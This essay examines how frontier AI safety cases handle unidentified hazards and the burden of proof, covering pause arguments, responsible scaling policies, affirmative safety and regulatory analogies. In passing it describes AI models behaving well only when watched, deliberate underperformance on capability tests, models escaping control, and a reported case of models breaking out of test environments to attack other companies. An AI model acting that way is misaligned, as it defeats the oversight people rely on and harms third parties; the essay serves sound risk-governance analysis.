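# Unknown unknowns and the burden of proof in frontier AI safety cases

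## What a safety case claims and what it can leave out

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore installations write safety cases for their regulators, and makers of aircraft and self-driving cars also write them. Since 2024, a growing number of researchers have proposed safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Engineers usually list the ways the system could do harm, then show that each is unlikely or contained. But AI models acquire abilities that their developers did not design and sometimes discover late, so the list may be incomplete. Some people think the possibility of unlisted dangers is a reason to stop building more capable systems, or at least to make developers prove safety first, while others think it justifies neither.

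British nuclear regulation formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Before that, a company in a dangerous industry mostly had to show that its designs followed the rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s weakened confidence in that approach, because a company could follow every rule without asking whether its system as a whole was safe.

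### The parts of a safety case

The standard definition comes from a British military document, Defence Standard 00-56, and appears in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* entry. A safety case is "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", and it must make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". Because of that last phrase, a safety case can only be written for a model in a particular use.

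Buhl and colleagues break the definition of a safety case into four components. The objectives define "safe enough"; their example is a chance below one in ten million per year of an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The arguments connect the evidence to the objectives. The evidence includes test results, expert judgements and records of procedures. The scope sets the conditions under which the safety case holds, including who has access to the model, with which safeguards, and for how long. The scope is very broad for a chatbot open to anyone with a free account, and Buhl and colleagues concede that assessing every risk scenario individually is virtually impossible.

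Most later work on the arguments in a safety case follows *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024). The paper sorts these arguments into four types and illustrates each with a reason why a robber will not steal a diamond.

- Inability: the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. (The robber is an infant.)
- Control: the developer's restrictions, such as monitoring or isolation, prevent the system from causing one. (The robber is in jail.)
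- Trustworthiness: the system could cause one but reliably behaves as intended. (The robber does not steal.)
- Deference: credible AI advisers judge the system safe. (The head of the security firm vouches for the diamond.)

They expect developers to move down this list as models grow more capable, and think strong arguments for very capable models will need research that nobody has done yet. The British government's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, took a similar view in 2024. Its *Safety cases at AISI* applies the military definition to AI but warns that nobody could yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of the time.

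Before making any of these arguments, someone has to decide what counts as a catastrophe and how one might happen. Clymer and colleagues make this an early step. Developers replace the vague claim that the system "won't cause a catastrophe" with specific outcomes, such as the model's weights (its trained parameters) leaving the server, and then argue that those outcomes will not occur. The *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which deals with cyberattacks, also starts from risk models. It derives test tasks from them and infers that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if it fails those tasks. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes this order as usual in safety-critical industries, where developers first identify hazards and then argue that the safeguards against each one are sufficient.

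Safety cases have a good record of acceptance in aviation and rail partly because engineers build aircraft and trains to a specification and can trace what happens when each component fails. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that classical assurance of this kind assumes someone has analysed all the hazards. They doubt that this assumption carries over to AI, since developers train a large model on a simple objective, such as predicting the next word, and find out afterwards what it can do. The search for hazards has also been fairly informal so far. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* noted in mid-2025 that the leading companies' safety frameworks mention expert workshops, internal discussion and forecasting but no systematic method for finding hazards.

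### Five hazards and a remainder

Suppose a company wants to release a model for one year. Its safety team lists five hazards: the model could help someone make a biological weapon, carry out a major cyberattack, let thieves obtain its weights, copy itself to servers outside the company's control, or commit fraud large enough to disrupt a banking system. For each hazard, the team produces good evidence that the chance of it causing a catastrophe during the year is at most 1 in 10,000.

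The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, whether or not the events are independent. So the team adds up its five figures and gets 5 in 10,000, or 1 in 2,000. Clymer and colleagues mention 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000, as an example of an acceptable limit for a deployment. The model seems to pass, since the team's total is half that limit.

But the team has only bounded the chance of a catastrophe through one of the five listed routes. The figure of 1 in 2,000 holds for the model as a whole only if there is no sixth route. Writing p₁ to pₙ for the bounds on n listed hazards, and u for the risk from unidentified hazards, the general form is:

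total risk ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ + u

Everything the team has done concerns the p terms. The table shows how much the result depends on the other one.

| Value of u | Upper bound on total risk | Part of the bound due to the five listed hazards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 2,000 | all |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 1,700 | 83% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | about 1 in 95 | 5% |

If u is 1 in 10,000, the omission hardly matters. If u is 1 in 100, the bound is about ten times the limit, and further work on the five listed hazards is close to useless because eliminating all of them would only lower the bound from 1.05% to 1%. The limit is 1 in 1,000 and the listed hazards already account for 1 in 2,000, so u is small enough for the safety case to succeed only if it is at most 1 in 2,000.

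The completeness claim is the assumption that u is small enough. A developer can make it and still admit that the list is incomplete, because the claim is only that the missing items add little risk. The missing items aren't always exotic. For instance, two systems that are harmless separately may do damage together, which is why Clymer and colleagues have developers examine interactions between systems after examining each system alone. An interaction that the team never considered is part of u, even if the team studied both systems thoroughly.

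Some engineers already state the completeness claim explicitly. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) treats the completeness of a machine-learning component's requirements as a separate part of the argument, and ties it to an understanding of every way the component could contribute to a hazardous event. A checklist can help, but experts then have to judge whether the checklist itself is complete.

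In the frontier AI literature, the claim tends to be part of another premise. For Clymer and colleagues, the last step of an inability argument is to show that the red team (the people the developer asks to attack its own system) is "sufficiently competitive" with users, and with the AI itself, at finding ways to cause harm. They say that red teams will miss some. The developer must show that real attackers will not do much better, or that the model is so far from dangerous that it would not matter if they did. Control arguments rely on the same premise, although a restriction such as isolation may also block harms that nobody listed.

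Feakins and colleagues argue that safety cases for AI too often present a system as safe because the developer looked for problems at the point of release and found none. They contrast this with aerospace, where engineers rely on decisions made throughout an aircraft's design as well as on the fact that it did not crash in testing. The objection seems to apply most strongly to u. A search that finds nothing is evidence of a small u only to the extent that it would have found a problem if one existed. UK AISI makes nearly the same point when it asks for positive reasons to trust a failed search, such as a red team with the skill and the incentive to succeed. This doesn't imply that u is large in any given case, but it does mean that a developer who has bounded five hazards still needs a separate argument about the rest.

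### Three things people call unknown unknowns

The phrase "unknown unknowns" covers at least three situations, and people who argue about AI risk often slide between them.

Sometimes nobody has thought of the hazard. Examples can only come from past surprises, since naming a current hazard would mean someone had thought of it. Lee and colleagues cite prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in text it reads, as a behaviour that emerges only under deployment-like testing. Until someone thinks of a hazard, a developer can't learn of it by asking other people. The relevant arguments are indirect and concern how often similar systems have produced surprises, whether broad safeguards would contain a surprise whatever its cause, and whether more time or research would reveal it.

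In other cases somebody knows about the hazard, or would see it quickly, but the developer does not. A biologist may recognise a dangerous use that a software team would never think of. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case from military engineering, in which outside reviewers of a missile defence system found that it could launch inadvertently. One of the people involved credited the find partly to mindset, since the reviewers had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe. Outside review, disclosure between companies and a wider range of expertise are fairly well understood remedies, and a developer who skips them can hardly claim that the danger was unforeseeable. Clymer and colleagues warn that reviewers can also overlook a missing hazard, so these steps do not guarantee that it will be found.

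A safeguard can also fail in an unexpected way even when the hazard was already on the list. Barrett and colleagues sketch a hypothetical case in which a company promises to take its model offline within seven days of detecting a new type of cyberattack. The company has tested the procedure successfully, but a reviewer produces evidence that executives will not follow it under pressure, when a shutdown costs money. They call such a reason for doubt a defeater. Because the cyberattack was an identified hazard, this kind of surprise does not belong in u. It means that one of the p terms was too low, and the response is better testing or a backup that does not fail for the same reason.

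The distinction affects what past accidents can prove. An accident is evidence for a large u only if its cause was missing from the developer's list. If outsiders knew the cause, the accident mainly supports outside review, and if a known safeguard broke, it supports stronger safeguards. All three cases differ from a named hazard whose likelihood is uncertain, which an engineer can at least begin to study.

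### Who has to show what, and how firmly

If nobody can show whether u is small or large, the decision depends on rules about evidence. The burden of proof determines who must produce the evidence, and so who loses when it is inconclusive. The standard of proof determines how strong the evidence must be. In a criminal trial, the prosecution carries the burden, and the standard is proof beyond reasonable doubt.

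Suppose an outside team spends two months searching for hazards missing from the list in the five-hazard model and finds none. The reviewers agree that the search was competent, but also that it could have missed a serious hazard. They cannot say whether u is above or below 1 in 2,000, so the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. If the developer has to show that the AI model is safe, it may not release the model, but if a regulator has to show that the model is dangerous, the release goes ahead.

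Safety cases put the burden of proof on whoever claims that a system is safe. Buhl and colleagues describe the starting assumption as that a system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly otherwise. They leave the standard of proof more open, and it can vary without shifting the burden. Suppose the reviewers are 80% confident that u is under the limit. The developer has then met a standard of "more likely than not", but not one of 95% confidence.

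This confidence is different from the risk limit. Barrett and colleagues explain the difference with a weather forecaster who predicts sunshine tomorrow and whose forecasts of this kind are right 95% of the time. The 95% measures how far to trust the forecaster's prediction. In a safety case, the prediction is that "the risk is below 1 in 1,000".

Barrett and colleagues argue that the confidence required should rise with the harm at stake, and they found that even a modest standard is hard to meet. In a seven-component fragment of a cyber safety case, 95% confidence in the conclusion required about 99.3% confidence in each component. Their calculation assumes that the components are independent and that all of them must hold, so an argument with several separate lines of support might need less confidence in each one. For cars and aircraft software, published engineering standards specify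 how much assurance is needed at a given level of risk. They found no equivalent for frontier AI, so each developer was left to decide for itself how much was enough.

The burden of proof and the standard of proof can partly offset each other. If a developer and a regulator have the same evidence, requiring the developer to be 90% sure that a model is safe is roughly equivalent to letting the regulator block it on slightly more than a 10% chance that it is unsafe. In practice they rarely have the same evidence, because the developer has the model, the staff and the test results. Whoever carries the burden has a reason to gather evidence, and this incentive may matter more than the exact percentage.

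### Precaution and the four positions

Arguments about uncertain dangers often appeal to the precautionary principle, which has a weak and a strong form. The weak form holds that uncertainty about a harm does not justify failing to act against it. A government that accepts it cannot dismiss unidentified hazards merely because nobody has proved that they exist, but it can still choose a mild response or, after weighing the downsides, none. The strong form holds that no activity should go ahead until someone has shown it to be safe. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, but leaves the standard of proof unstated unless "shown" has an agreed meaning. Applied to frontier AI, the strong form would forbid the company to release the five-hazard model until it had bounded u, and the ban would be permanent if nobody can ever bound u.

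Four positions on frontier scaling, the development of AI systems more capable than any existing ones, differ largely in how they handle the risk from unidentified hazards. Advocates of a pause hold that developers should stop scaling until someone can bound that risk. Advocates of affirmative safety cases would allow each new step once the developer has made a safety case for it and an independent authority has accepted that case. Supporters of threshold frameworks would let scaling continue until a specified capability or warning sign appears, and would then require specified safeguards. Others would leave the burden of proof on those who want to limit development, requiring them first to produce evidence of a particular danger rather than the mere possibility of an unidentified one.

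## The case for stopping until unidentified risks are bounded

In 2023, the AI company Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy (RSP), a type of threshold framework. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano welcomed such policies in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) and invited critics to point out concrete ways they fail to manage risk. Joe Collman, another AI safety researcher, asked in reply whether "an unknown unknown causes a catastrophe" would count. He thought this was sufficient reason to stop, whether or not it was concrete, unless somebody had a clear argument that a bit more scaling would help with safety.

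That exception would let a developer continue without a bound on u, the risk from unidentified hazards, if it showed that the next step would reduce risk overall. It could not continue merely because nobody had found a danger. More capable models might reduce risk by speeding up safety research, and Collman asked Christiano how much faster his own work would go with AI assistants.

Anthropic expected to need an affirmative case for safety once its models became much more capable, and Christiano thought making that case would take new science. Collman worried that the developer would instead present state-of-the-art tools for all known problems and say that it did not expect any others. In the five-hazard model, that developer would have bounded the p terms but only assumed that u is negligible.

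Collman set out the standard he wanted in comments on *RSPs are pauses done right* (Evan Hubinger, 2023), an Anthropic researcher's defence of responsible scaling policies. Developers would need strong evidence that there are no unknown catastrophic problems, and finding none with the best current methods would not be enough. No developer could meet this standard if it were read literally. But he added that if the risk is hard to estimate, developers should pause until they can estimate it more accurately, so a good enough estimate could presumably end the pause even if the estimated risk were above zero.

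Collman told Christiano that another commenter, aysja, had put the point best. He seems to have meant a comment on Hubinger's post. That comment describes what would meet the burden of proof, though it never mentions the burden itself. For a technology that might kill everyone, aysja expected a plan offering "multiple 9's of confidence", meaning something like 99.9% rather than 90%. In the same comment, aysja accepts that nobody could offer this yet and asks developers to say so prominently.

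aysja also feared that pressure for concrete proposals would push researchers towards whatever they could already measure. The comparison was with neuroscience, where researchers record reaction times and brain activity while changing the number of green blocks on a screen, and call the result a finding about attention. Over a beer, according to aysja, many of them admit that they have no idea what attention is.

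### Training on the test set

Collman compared fixing known problems to "training on the test set". Developers normally test a machine learning model on examples it did not see in training. If those examples leak into the training data, the model may do well because it has memorised the answers, and its score no longer measures how well it would handle new ones. Safety researchers risk the same mistake when they find a failure, adjust the model until the failure disappears, and then cite its disappearance as evidence that the model is safe.

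Suppose researchers know 40 ways to get dangerous instructions out of a model, and the developer builds a filter that blocks all 40. This is little evidence that the filter would block a 41st, because the developer kept adjusting it until it passed. If the researchers had kept ten of the methods secret and the filter still blocked nine of them, the developer would have some evidence about how it handles unfamiliar methods. In a similar suggestion to Christiano, Collman wondered whether researchers should keep some known problems private, because he would trust safeguards more if they solved types of problems that their designers did not know about.

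This would help most with hazards that the developer has missed but somebody else has noticed. It helps less with hazards that nobody has thought of, because somebody has already found even the ten secret methods, and they may resemble the other 30 more than they resemble anything still undiscovered. Secrecy also keeps the designers from fixing weaknesses that nobody tells them about.

### Mines that nobody can detect yet

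Collman returned to the subject in April 2025 with Rogero and Brewer in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, which reviewed the safety frameworks of five AI companies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superhuman AI could cause human extinction, published the article in a series that presents its authors' own views.

Collman and colleagues compare frontier AI development to walking into a minefield, where a person has to avoid the mines they can detect, get better at detecting mines, and avoid stepping on the ones they still cannot detect. They credit the companies with some work on the first two but find almost no plan for the third. Better detection will help later, but it doesn't protect anyone from an undetected mine under the next step, so the comparison supports standing still.

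Mature industries, they argue, assume that they have probably missed something important. Oil companies distinguish risks that they have formally documented from those that the organisation did not expect, even if some employee did, and they investigate accidents and near misses partly to find and document the unexpected ones. Nuclear plants have enough redundancy that operators can often recover even from several unprecedented failures. The nuclear example seems more relevant to an extreme AI catastrophe, because there might be no survivors to learn from it.

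Collman and colleagues want each developer to estimate the total risk it is creating, including from unknown unknowns, and to state how much residual risk it will accept and how it reached both figures. They accept that the estimate may be a guess. They say NASA frequently publishes its estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure, along with the level of risk that would make it halt. A developer that understands its models poorly would have to report great uncertainty, which they would regard as an honest result.

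After making the estimate, the developer should either stop or explain why continuing is worth the risk. This is milder than Collman's 2023 request, because a developer could publish a figure of 5% for u and argue that the benefits outweigh the risk. The three authors doubt that developers would do this. They suspect that honest figures would look unacceptable whatever the benefits, and that companies avoid producing them for this reason.

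### The argument step by step

The argument for stopping combines four claims about the world with a rule about what to do:

1. An AI catastrophe could be irreversible, so people might not get a chance to learn from it.
2. The hazards on a developer's list are not a representative sample of all hazards, so success against them does not show that the others are rare or mild.
3. A more capable system can fail in ways that earlier systems did not, so their safety record may not carry over.
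4. The failure may come before any warning that people recognise.
5. If developers cannot bound the chance of an irreversible catastrophe, they should not take the step that risks it, unless the step itself makes people safer.

It follows that developers should stop scaling until they can bound the risk.

The strength of the argument from irreversibility depends on what u consists of. Extinction is permanent, but people can rebuild a collapsed banking system and write stricter rules. If nearly all the unidentified hazards were recoverable in this way, trial and error would be painful but possible. Collman and colleagues rely on extinction as the upper limit, and note that the leading developers talk about it themselves.

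The claim that hazard lists are unrepresentative is hard to dispute, but the missing hazards could be milder or more severe than the listed ones. Safety teams presumably look hardest for the worst harms, so the ones they miss might be milder on average. On the other hand, a developer may leave a hazard off because it is poorly understood, as Collman and colleagues note Anthropic did with highly persuasive AI. They also point to cybersecurity, where defending 99% of the places an enemy could attack may mean succeeding only 1% of the time, because the enemy attacks the places left undefended. This is a strong reply when a human attacker or the AI model itself is looking for weaknesses, but it is weaker for accidents, where nothing is searching for gaps.

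Both sides accept that more capable models can do new things, and expect a model that improves at one dangerous task to improve at others. Hubinger thinks this makes testing easier, because a test for almost any dangerous capability should give warning of the rest. Collman and colleagues worry instead that a model that has crossed a listed threshold has probably also crossed some that nobody listed, so safeguards against the listed danger may not protect against the unlisted ones.

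Hubinger's view seems more convincing for deciding when to worry, and theirs for deciding whether the safeguards are enough. However, a test can fail even as an alarm. One commenter on Hubinger's post predicted that developers would train models to do badly on the capabilities being tested, which would weaken the link between those capabilities and the rest. Testers may also fail to bring out what a model can do. If nobody had thought of asking models to reason step by step before answering (chain-of-thought prompting), testers would have underestimated them.

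Christiano disagrees most with the claim about warnings. He expected stronger signs of dangerous capabilities before anything catastrophic happened, and he put the chance that Anthropic's next threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe at well over 90%. In a later comment on his post, he said he worried less about undetected failures than about how people would respond. Managing these risks seemed extremely difficult to him even once they were visible, and he thought almost all the danger lay there. Someone who shares this view will put more effort into preparing for the warning than into stopping before it arrives. Neither man had much data to settle the disagreement, which depends largely on how often AI systems have failed in ways nobody foresaw.

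### When ignorance is a reason to stop

Even if all four factual claims are true, they show only that developers are ignorant of a risk that might be serious. The conclusion that developers should halt also depends on the rule about irreversible catastrophes, and philosophers have tried to say when such a rule is reasonable.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a limited version in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He starts from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Someone who applied this rule to every decision would be absurdly cautious and might never cross a road. Building on John Rawls's conditions, Gardiner argues that maximin makes sense when decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, care relatively little about the gains they give up by playing safe, and would otherwise risk an unacceptable outcome. He also requires the threat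 to be realistic, which rules out appeals to merely imaginable disasters.

A supporter of stopping could argue that frontier AI meets these conditions. Nobody has a reliable probability for u, and extinction is plainly unacceptable. The condition that people care little about the gains is harder to meet. Supporters can say that a pause only postpones AI's benefits, but a patient who will die before a delayed treatment arrives loses everything, and it would be odd to say that this patient cares little about the treatment. Stopping must also be fairly safe itself, and critics of precaution deny that it is.

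Gardiner's conditions are also in tension with the demand that developers publish an estimate of u. A developer that could estimate u reliably would have the probabilities that maximin is supposed to do without, and could weigh risks against benefits. Publishing an unreliable estimate would not justify going ahead. The two can be reconciled if the estimate is treated as a report of how little the developer knows. But then publishing it should not be enough to end a pause, and the developer would also have to show that the estimate deserves trust.

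Nassim Taleb and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle*, start from repeated exposure instead. They separate harms that stay local, from which a society recovers, from ruin, from which it does not. If each step carries an independent chance p of ruin, the chance of ruin within n steps is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each step carries an independent probability p > 0 of ruin, the probability of ruin within n steps approaches 1 as n grows, however small p is. Ruin ends the sequence and destroys the benefits of earlier steps, so those benefits can't offset it.

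A commenter on *RSPs are pauses done right* gave a figure that might be used to apply this to AI. He did not expect the next generation of models to cause extinction, but he did not trust anyone's intuition enough to put the risk below 1% for each tenfold increase in computing power. With about eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths. The table applies the formula to his 1% and to 1 in 2,000, the highest value of u at which the safety case in the five-hazard model could succeed.

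| Number of steps | Chance of ruin at 1 in 100 per step | Chance of ruin at 1 in 2,000 per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 39% | 2.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 4.9% |

At a 1% risk per step, the chance of getting through ten steps unharmed is still about 90%, so a short run without disaster is weak evidence that the risk is lower. But the formula also applies only if the risk stays the same. If the first step has a 1% risk and each later step has half the risk of the one before, the total risk stays below 2% however many steps there are. So the ruin argument supports stopping only if developers aren't making each step safer quickly enough. If they are, it mostly supports paying close attention to the first few steps.

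Taleb and colleagues conclude that when an action could cause ruin and science cannot show that it is almost certainly safe, the burden of proof falls on whoever proposes it. They applied this argument to genetically modified crops, which many scientists consider no riskier than conventional ones. Their critics mostly deny that such crops could cause ruin at all. Because the argument assumes that ruin is possible, anyone who applies it to AI has to show that AI could really cause ruin.

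### Moving the burden "by fiat"

Christiano's reply to Collman resembled Gardiner's requirement that the threat be realistic. He agreed that unknown unknowns were a valid basis for concern, but said that nobody gets to move the burden of proof "by fiat". People who want governments or developers to act have to convince them that an unknown unknown could cause a catastrophe before a company would stop. He did not think the bare possibility would persuade them. He thought responsible scaling policies were an improvement because critics can examine a developer's exact commitments but not a vague promise to be safe.

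He himself saw a small but non-negligible risk even before Anthropic's models reached the capabilities that would trigger its next level of safeguards. He would have voted for a lower trigger, or for stricter protection around any model larger than LLaMA, which Meta had released earlier that year. But he regarded this as one vote, and wanted to persuade others or find a workable compromise.

Collman agreed that a specific conversation was much better than none. He still expected the people in it to be overconfident, because they would forget that solving every known problem is not enough. He also thought regulation would adapt only to problems with concrete new evidence, so it should cover unidentified hazards from the beginning. He reminded Christiano that, as one of the most influential people on the issue, Christiano might change officials' minds before settling for a compromise.

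This seems reasonable as political advice. Collman had also warned, in his comments on Hubinger's post, that safety researchers might support a policy believing it implied a later pause, and that companies might then interpret it differently when the time came. A later comment on *RSPs are pauses done right* suggests that he had a point. It quotes an interview in which Holden Karnofsky, an early advocate of such policies, says they were never a promise to pause regardless of what other developers did.

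Christiano had asked for a reason to expect that a catastrophe would come before a company stopped, but Collman's answer did not give one. Another comment on Hubinger's post, apparently also by Collman, says there is no guarantee that people will get compelling evidence that a path is deadly before they take it, and that the available evidence may be abstract and indirect. That is true, but people could say the same about any disaster they fear, so supporters of stopping need another reason to treat AI differently. They can point to the record of past surprises and to how poorly developers understand their models. Both are evidence about unidentified hazards as a group, and supporters can hardly offer more than that.

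### What would end the pause

Hubinger had a different objection. If people who want a pause have a condition in mind for ending it, he wrote, they should ask developers to put that condition in their policies. If they have none, they are asking for a permanent stop, which he considered unrealistic for now. One commenter answered that scaling should resume once scientists understand much better how to build highly capable AI without a large risk of extinction. The commenter said that nobody could yet turn this into a test, so a pause would have to remain somewhat vague.

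Collman thought a policy could include such a condition before anyone knew how to test it. The policy could specify what the eventual test must show and who must approve it. For example, he suggested requiring any two of three named outside researchers to agree that a test of how well the developer understands its model was good enough. He cared less about their expertise than about their caution, especially whether they took seriously how much is unknown.

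Hubinger and Collman held similar views on what the condition should be. Hubinger hoped that tests of understanding would eventually catch unknown unknowns, because a developer that understood its model well enough would notice problems that its other tests had missed. He preferred to leave a blank space in the policies for these tests, since any test written at the time would be too easy to game. Collman's panel would have filled that space provisionally, and would have prevented a developer from deciding for itself, under commercial pressure, that it had learned enough.

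### Does the argument prove too much?

Every new technology has unidentified hazards. Nobody could have bounded all the dangers of the first cars or antibiotics, and if the argument for stopping would have forbidden both, it must be flawed.

People drove mass-produced cars for more than fifty years before the three-point seat belt was invented, and many died as a result. Collman and colleagues argue that society could survive this delay because car crashes were never going to end civilisation. The same is true of most inventions. A bridge may collapse for reasons no engineer foresaw, but it won't kill a billion people. The claim about irreversibility therefore applies to almost no technology in history.

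A few other projects have raised fears on the same scale, and scientists have sometimes bounded the risk without listing every way it could arise. Before the Large Hadron Collider opened, some people worried that its collisions might destroy the Earth. Physicists replied that cosmic rays had been causing collisions at least as energetic for billions of years without destroying it. This argument covers even mechanisms that nobody has imagined, because it depends only on the Earth having survived. Nobody has a comparable record for AI models more capable than any built so far.

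Supporters of stopping can distinguish frontier AI from nuclear power, which countries use despite the possibility of severe accidents. *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* argues that engineers are far less uncertain about a nuclear plant than AI developers are about their next model, and that in risk management "we don't know" counts as a failure. A reactor accident also has a limited reach. Research on engineered pathogens is harder to distinguish from frontier AI, because its worst outcomes could be global and hard to bound. The argument for stopping may therefore restrict some of that research too, which many supporters would probably accept.

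So the argument does not forbid every new technology. It may also apply to less of frontier AI than its supporters want, because it depends on extinction being a realistic outcome of the next step. Hubinger wrote in 2023 that he would be very surprised if the next generation of models posed a substantial risk of this kind. If a developer could show that its next model was too weak to cause extinction by any route, it would have bounded the irreversible part of u without naming any hazard. Supporters of stopping would then ask how the developer knew, since tests measure only the abilities that testers think to look for and manage to bring out.

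## The case for making developers prove safety before each step

Some researchers would let a developer take each step if it first convinced someone else that the step was safe. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies building high-risk AI should have to show a regulator that their activities keep risks below set limits. A lack of clear evidence of danger would not be enough. Like calls for a pause, this proposal puts the burden of proof on the developer, but it assumes that a developer could meet it with enough work.

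### What the developer would have to show

The regulator would choose the categories of risk and an acceptable limit for each, and the developer would have to show that its development and deployment practices stay within those limits. Wasil and colleagues offer illustrative limits, from 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock to 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons or a loss of control over AI systems. They don't specify a period, so a regulator would still have to decide whether 1 in 100,000 means per year, per model or over the life of the company.

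Most of the categories describe outcomes, not how they come about. "AI systems escape human control" covers an escape by any route, including one nobody has imagined. The risk of reaching a listed outcome by an unforeseen route therefore counts towards the limit for that outcome, so the developer cannot claim to have met the limit without bounding part of u, the risk from unidentified hazards. One category also covers serious threats to national security that the other categories miss. If the list omits an outcome altogether, the responsibility seems to lie with the regulator, which wrote the list.

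The proposal limits each category of risk separately but doesn't cap the total. A developer that only just met all eight example limits could have a combined risk of about 1 in 450, nearly all of it from the two categories with the loosest limits. A regulator concerned about overall risk would need to cap the total as well.

Wasil and colleagues sort the technical evidence by source. Behavioural evidence comes from a model's outputs, and it is more convincing when the test inputs are more numerous and varied. But a model may behave well only because it detects a test, so they also want evidence about what happens inside it. They suggest giving the developer 100 models that behave identically on the test inputs. An unknown number of these models follow instructions only when they infer that they are being watched, and the developer passes if it can identify them from their internal workings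 alone. Developmental evidence would come from the training process, ideally as a mathematical guarantee about the kind of model it can produce.

Much of this evidence did not exist in 2024. Wasil and colleagues knew of few formal guarantees for frontier systems, and of no work on model internals that could meaningfully strengthen an argument for safety. They also wanted evidence about the company itself, including its security, safety culture and ability to respond to an emergency. The ability to respond may matter most for u, since an emergency plan can help with a danger that nobody predicted.

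Their standard is also strict about anomalies. They cite the physicist Richard Feynman, who investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Hot gas had eroded the seals in the shuttle's boosters on earlier flights, and managers took some comfort because the seals had held. Feynman thought the erosion was a warning, because the designers had not expected or fully understood it. A developer held to this standard could not dismiss strange behaviour in a model merely because it had done no harm so far.

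### Who knows and who profits

The developer can usually produce evidence more cheaply than a regulator can, and it decides which studies to run. If the regulator has to prove danger, the developer benefits from skipping an experiment that might reveal it, because there are then no results to hand over. A developer that has to prove safety instead delays its own product by skipping that experiment.

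Developers also gain from moving quickly, while other people bear much of the risk. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (2026), which carries New York Times reporting, describes two employees who told executives that OpenAI was not adequately monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked other companies. A spokesman said OpenAI took such reports seriously but recognised it needed to move faster on security.

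In that exchange, the burden of proof was on the employees, who had to persuade executives that the monitoring was bad enough to justify a delay. Under an affirmative rule, the executives would have had to show that it was good enough to proceed.

Making companies pay for the damage they cause gives them a reason to be careful without anyone having to approve their plans. But a company can lose no more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter it from risking a catastrophe that would cost far more, and nobody can sue after an extinction. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that he would accept some accidental interference with other people's systems if OpenAI could easily pay for the damage and did pay. He thinks the situation is very different if the damage could be unbounded.

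These are good reasons to make the developer produce the evidence, but not to let it judge that evidence. The developer has an interest in the result, which is a reason to distrust its studies. Drug companies, which have the same conflict of interest, run most of their own trials, but a public agency decides whether the results are good enough.

### Drugs, nuclear plants and aircraft

David Robinson, who oversaw safety reports for 12 model launches at OpenAI, argues that learning by trial and error "guarantees periodic failures" and that AI companies should operate more like nuclear plants or busy airports (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is 'Broken'*, 2026). Nuclear plants and aircraft need approval before they can operate, and new drugs need it before companies can sell them. But when legislators wrote these rules, people knew much more about some of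 the hazards than others.

American drug companies have had to provide evidence of safety since 1938, the year after a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about 100 people. However, a company could still start selling a new drug if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object in time. In 1962, Congress began requiring the agency's explicit approval. Companies must now also show through well-controlled studies that a drug works, in addition to showing that it is safe.

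Congress acted because of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 children, mostly outside the United States. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had kept it off the American market by repeatedly rejecting the manufacturer's evidence as inadequate. Her early objections concerned the quality of the data and signs of nerve damage in adults, although she also asked about pregnancy some months before doctors reported the link to birth defects. The burden of proof therefore gave some protection against a hazard that nobody had yet established. But it did not stop the company from giving the drug to about 20,000 Americans as an experimental treatment while it waited for approval, so the 1962 law also tightened the rules on testing.

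Drug regulators can work without a complete list of hazards because a trial compares outcomes in treated and untreated patients, whatever causes them. Biologists did not identify the main protein through which thalidomide harms a foetus until 2010. A trial can also bound a risk that nobody has identified. If none of 3,000 patients has a serious reaction, the true rate is probably below about 1 in 1,000. To support a limit of 1 in 100,000 in the same way, a developer would need about 300,000 independent trials of its model without a catastrophe. No one could run such a test for extinction, because a single failure would kill everyone. Drug trials are acceptable partly because any harm is confined to a limited number of patients who have agreed to take part.

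No commercial nuclear plant was running in the United States when Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, yet a company needed one licence to build a plant and another to operate it. A 1957 government study estimated that the worst accident might kill 3,400 people. Engineers did know that a reactor would do most of its harm by releasing radioactive material from its core. They relied on defence in depth, which means using several barriers in a row so that one failure is not enough to cause a release.

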